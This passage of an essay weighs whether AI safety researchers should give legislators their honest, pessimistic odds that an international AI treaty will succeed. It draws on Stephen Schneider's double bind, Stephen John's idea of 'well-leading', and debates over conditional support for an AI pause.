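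A scientist can also lose standing with colleagues. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, treats this as separate from losing the public's trust, because only other scientists can judge whether research is objective. Van Eck and van der Meer suggest that scientists may fear their colleagues' judgment more than the public's. One commenter on *Safety researchers should take public stance* says that people at AI companies tend to be "cagier and less blunt" than they should be. The same pressure could make people sound more hopeful than they are among campaigners, or more pessimistic than they are at work.

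### Schneider's double bind

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider gave the most quoted account of the case for holding back. In 1989 he told Discover magazine that scientists owe the public the whole truth, including every caveat, but also want to make the world better. He said that doing so takes media coverage, which requires dramatic statements and "little mention of any doubts." He said each scientist has to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

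Schneider's critics often left out the last sentence when they quoted him. The economist Julian Simon falsely attributed to him the statement that scientists should consider stretching the truth. Schneider (1996) protested that he had been complaining about sound bites. The physicist Paul Roman thought the accurate quotation was nearly as bad, and wrote in *We Shouldn't Have to Choose Between Effectiveness & Honesty* that a scientist has no alternative to being honest.

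Roman is right that Schneider's words seem to permit leaving out doubts. But nobody can give every caveat in twenty seconds, so speakers have to choose which to include. Schneider's solution was to use metaphors that convey both the urgency and the uncertainty, and to publish longer works for anyone who wanted the details. In a 1988 editorial, *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, he compared the climate to a set of dice on which greenhouse gases were replacing some cold faces with warm ones. Hot summers were becoming more likely, though no single one could prove that the dice were loaded.

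The researcher with the legislator could use the same device. A treaty is like one winning face on a ten-sided die, and working inspections would add another. That sentence takes a few seconds, and it includes both the doubt and what would change it. (If inspections were certain to work, the researcher's estimate would double to 20%.)

AI researchers might be tempted to leave out their doubts about whether a treaty will work, whereas for climate scientists the temptation is to omit doubts about the danger itself. Leaving out doubts about the treaty can do planners more harm, because it hides the need for a backup plan.

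### Do scientists owe the public full openness?

The philosopher Stephen John (2018), in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out his reasons before disputing them:

- A spokesperson may properly announce a scientific consensus that he or she privately doubts, and should keep quiet about private beliefs that nobody has reviewed.
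- Many people have a mistaken idea of how science works. Seeing it up close may therefore destroy trust that scientists deserve.
- Policymakers may take an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence. A falsely precise figure could then bring them closer to the truth than an honest range.

John calls the last practice "well-leading," the benevolent opposite of misleading. It doesn't justify telling the legislator 40%, because well-leading is supposed to leave the listener with a more accurate belief, and the hopeful answer would leave the legislator 30 points away from the researcher's best estimate. John also rules out "wishful speaking," which he contrasts with wishful thinking in *Science, truth and dictatorship*. In wishful speaking, wishes distort what people say rather than what they believe.

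His argument could justify a smaller adjustment. If the legislator treats any chance below 20% as zero, "unlikely but possible" may give a more accurate impression than "10%". The researcher could get the same result more openly by giving the number and explaining that it isn't zero.

Moore objects that well-leading assumes an audience that already trusts experts, and offers no guidance for when people start out suspicious. Figdor likewise thinks sincerity and openness matter most for institutions that can't count on public deference, and that science receives less deference than it did in the mid-twentieth century. AI researchers are in a weak position here because many work for companies that profit from the technology. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects the idea that experts may lie or conceal things to preserve trust.

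### Where machine-learning expertise ends

John's point about unreviewed beliefs is a better argument for restraint. A researcher who has spent years training AI models may know whether inspectors could detect a secret training run. But their view of what Chinese leaders would sign is probably a guess based on newspapers and conversations with colleagues. A legislator who hears both claims stated with the same confidence may give them equal weight.

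Schneider recommended saying which probabilities are objective and which are subjective, and explaining the basis for each. He also wanted scientists to separate questions about odds from questions about what to do, because deciding what to do depends on values. The conditional answer follows this advice if the researcher labels the 20% as a guess. The legislator can then decide whether a treaty with a 10% chance is worth working for.

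Declining to forecast is reasonable when a researcher has no basis for even a guess, but it has drawbacks. Schneider warned scientists who avoided public debate that they were leaving the job to others, who might do it badly. If AI researchers say nothing about treaties, legislators will still hear from industry lobbyists. Silence also seems to go against what the public wants. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* surveyed 71,922 people and found that in most countries, most people wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking.

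Researchers who decline to say whether they expect a treaty to fail also have to be consistent. If they answer questions about jobs, elections and the economy but refuse to discuss treaties, they will sound pessimistic anyway. If they withhold their doubts about China because the subject is outside machine learning, they shouldn't share their hopes about China either.

### Supporting a treaty one doesn't expect

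After giving the 10% estimate, the researcher could add, "If China accepted the same limits and inspectors could check them, I would support it." The legislator would then know that the researcher doubts the treaty's chances but not its value.

Naming a condition for supporting a treaty commits a researcher to more than forecasting its failure does. The condition has to be clear enough for other people to tell when governments have met it, and the researcher has to support the treaty publicly once they do. Until then, the researcher can't work against meeting the condition. Someone who says that inspections must come first and then argues against funding inspection research probably never wanted the treaty.

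Some commitments would require much greater sacrifices from researchers. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* proposes that researchers at the leading companies pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities together. They could take leave, walk out, or work only on safety projects. A conditional pledge like this would show that they meant what they said, which a remark to a legislator can't do.

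A speaker should be careful not to treat something people can choose to change as a fixed condition. In the comments on Leahy and Gabe's *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, one person wrote that if they ran the United States, they would slow AI down considerably but mostly pursue milder safety standards, because international coordination was weak. Another replied that running the United States would surely put them in a great position to seek that coordination.

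The wording of a condition can also determine whether it can be met. If Washington and Beijing each say, "We will limit AI if you do," they can both keep their word by starting on the same day. If each says, "We will limit AI once you have," neither will start, although both can claim to support a treaty.

People can use conditions as an excuse for doing nothing. In her blog post *AI pause the case for ASAP*, Katja Grace describes often hearing that AI developers should pause at some point, but not yet. Some people want to wait so that researchers will have the most advanced AI possible to study during the pause. Others think today's models aren't dangerous, or that the public will tolerate only a few months of pausing, which they want to save for later. Grace finds all this very questionable. None of these reasons is absurd, but people can repeat most of them every year unless they say which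 capability or event would change their minds.

Adding conditions has the same effect. Someone who requires five independent things to happen first, each with a 50% chance, has only about a 3% chance of having to act. To find out whether conditional support is sincere, a listener can ask what would count as meeting the condition, who would judge it, and what the speaker is doing to bring it about. Reviewing a proposal for inspection tools might be enough for a researcher to pass this test.

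### What the two sides disagree about

Hardly anyone in this dispute defends outright lying. Even the researchers whom Leahy and Gabe criticize said they avoided it and were merely being tactical. The argument is mostly about what a speaker may leave out. Leahy and Gabe object when researchers who want a halt don't say so. Some advocates would like researchers to keep quiet if they expect a treaty to fail. Either omission misleads legislators about what the researcher thinks, so it is hard to condemn only one. A researcher who wants a treaty and puts its chance of success at 10% should be willing to say both.

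The two sides also disagree about how people respond to a pessimistic forecast. If many people give up on a treaty when they hear it has a 10% chance of success, as the advocates fear, researchers should explain why it may still be worth the effort and what would improve the odds. They can do this without changing the number. It is easy in a meeting with a legislator but harder in an interview, because a journalist may print the number and cut the explanation. Researchers can reduce that risk by putting both in one short sentence, or by declining to give a number without the conditions it depends on.

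Finally, some of the disagreement is about the odds. An advocate who sincerely tells the legislator 40% is as candid as the pessimist who says 10%. Neither should change the figure to suit the other, but they can compare their reasons. If they agree that inspections have an even chance of working, they must disagree about whether governments would then sign, and the legislator can ask people who have negotiated with China about that.
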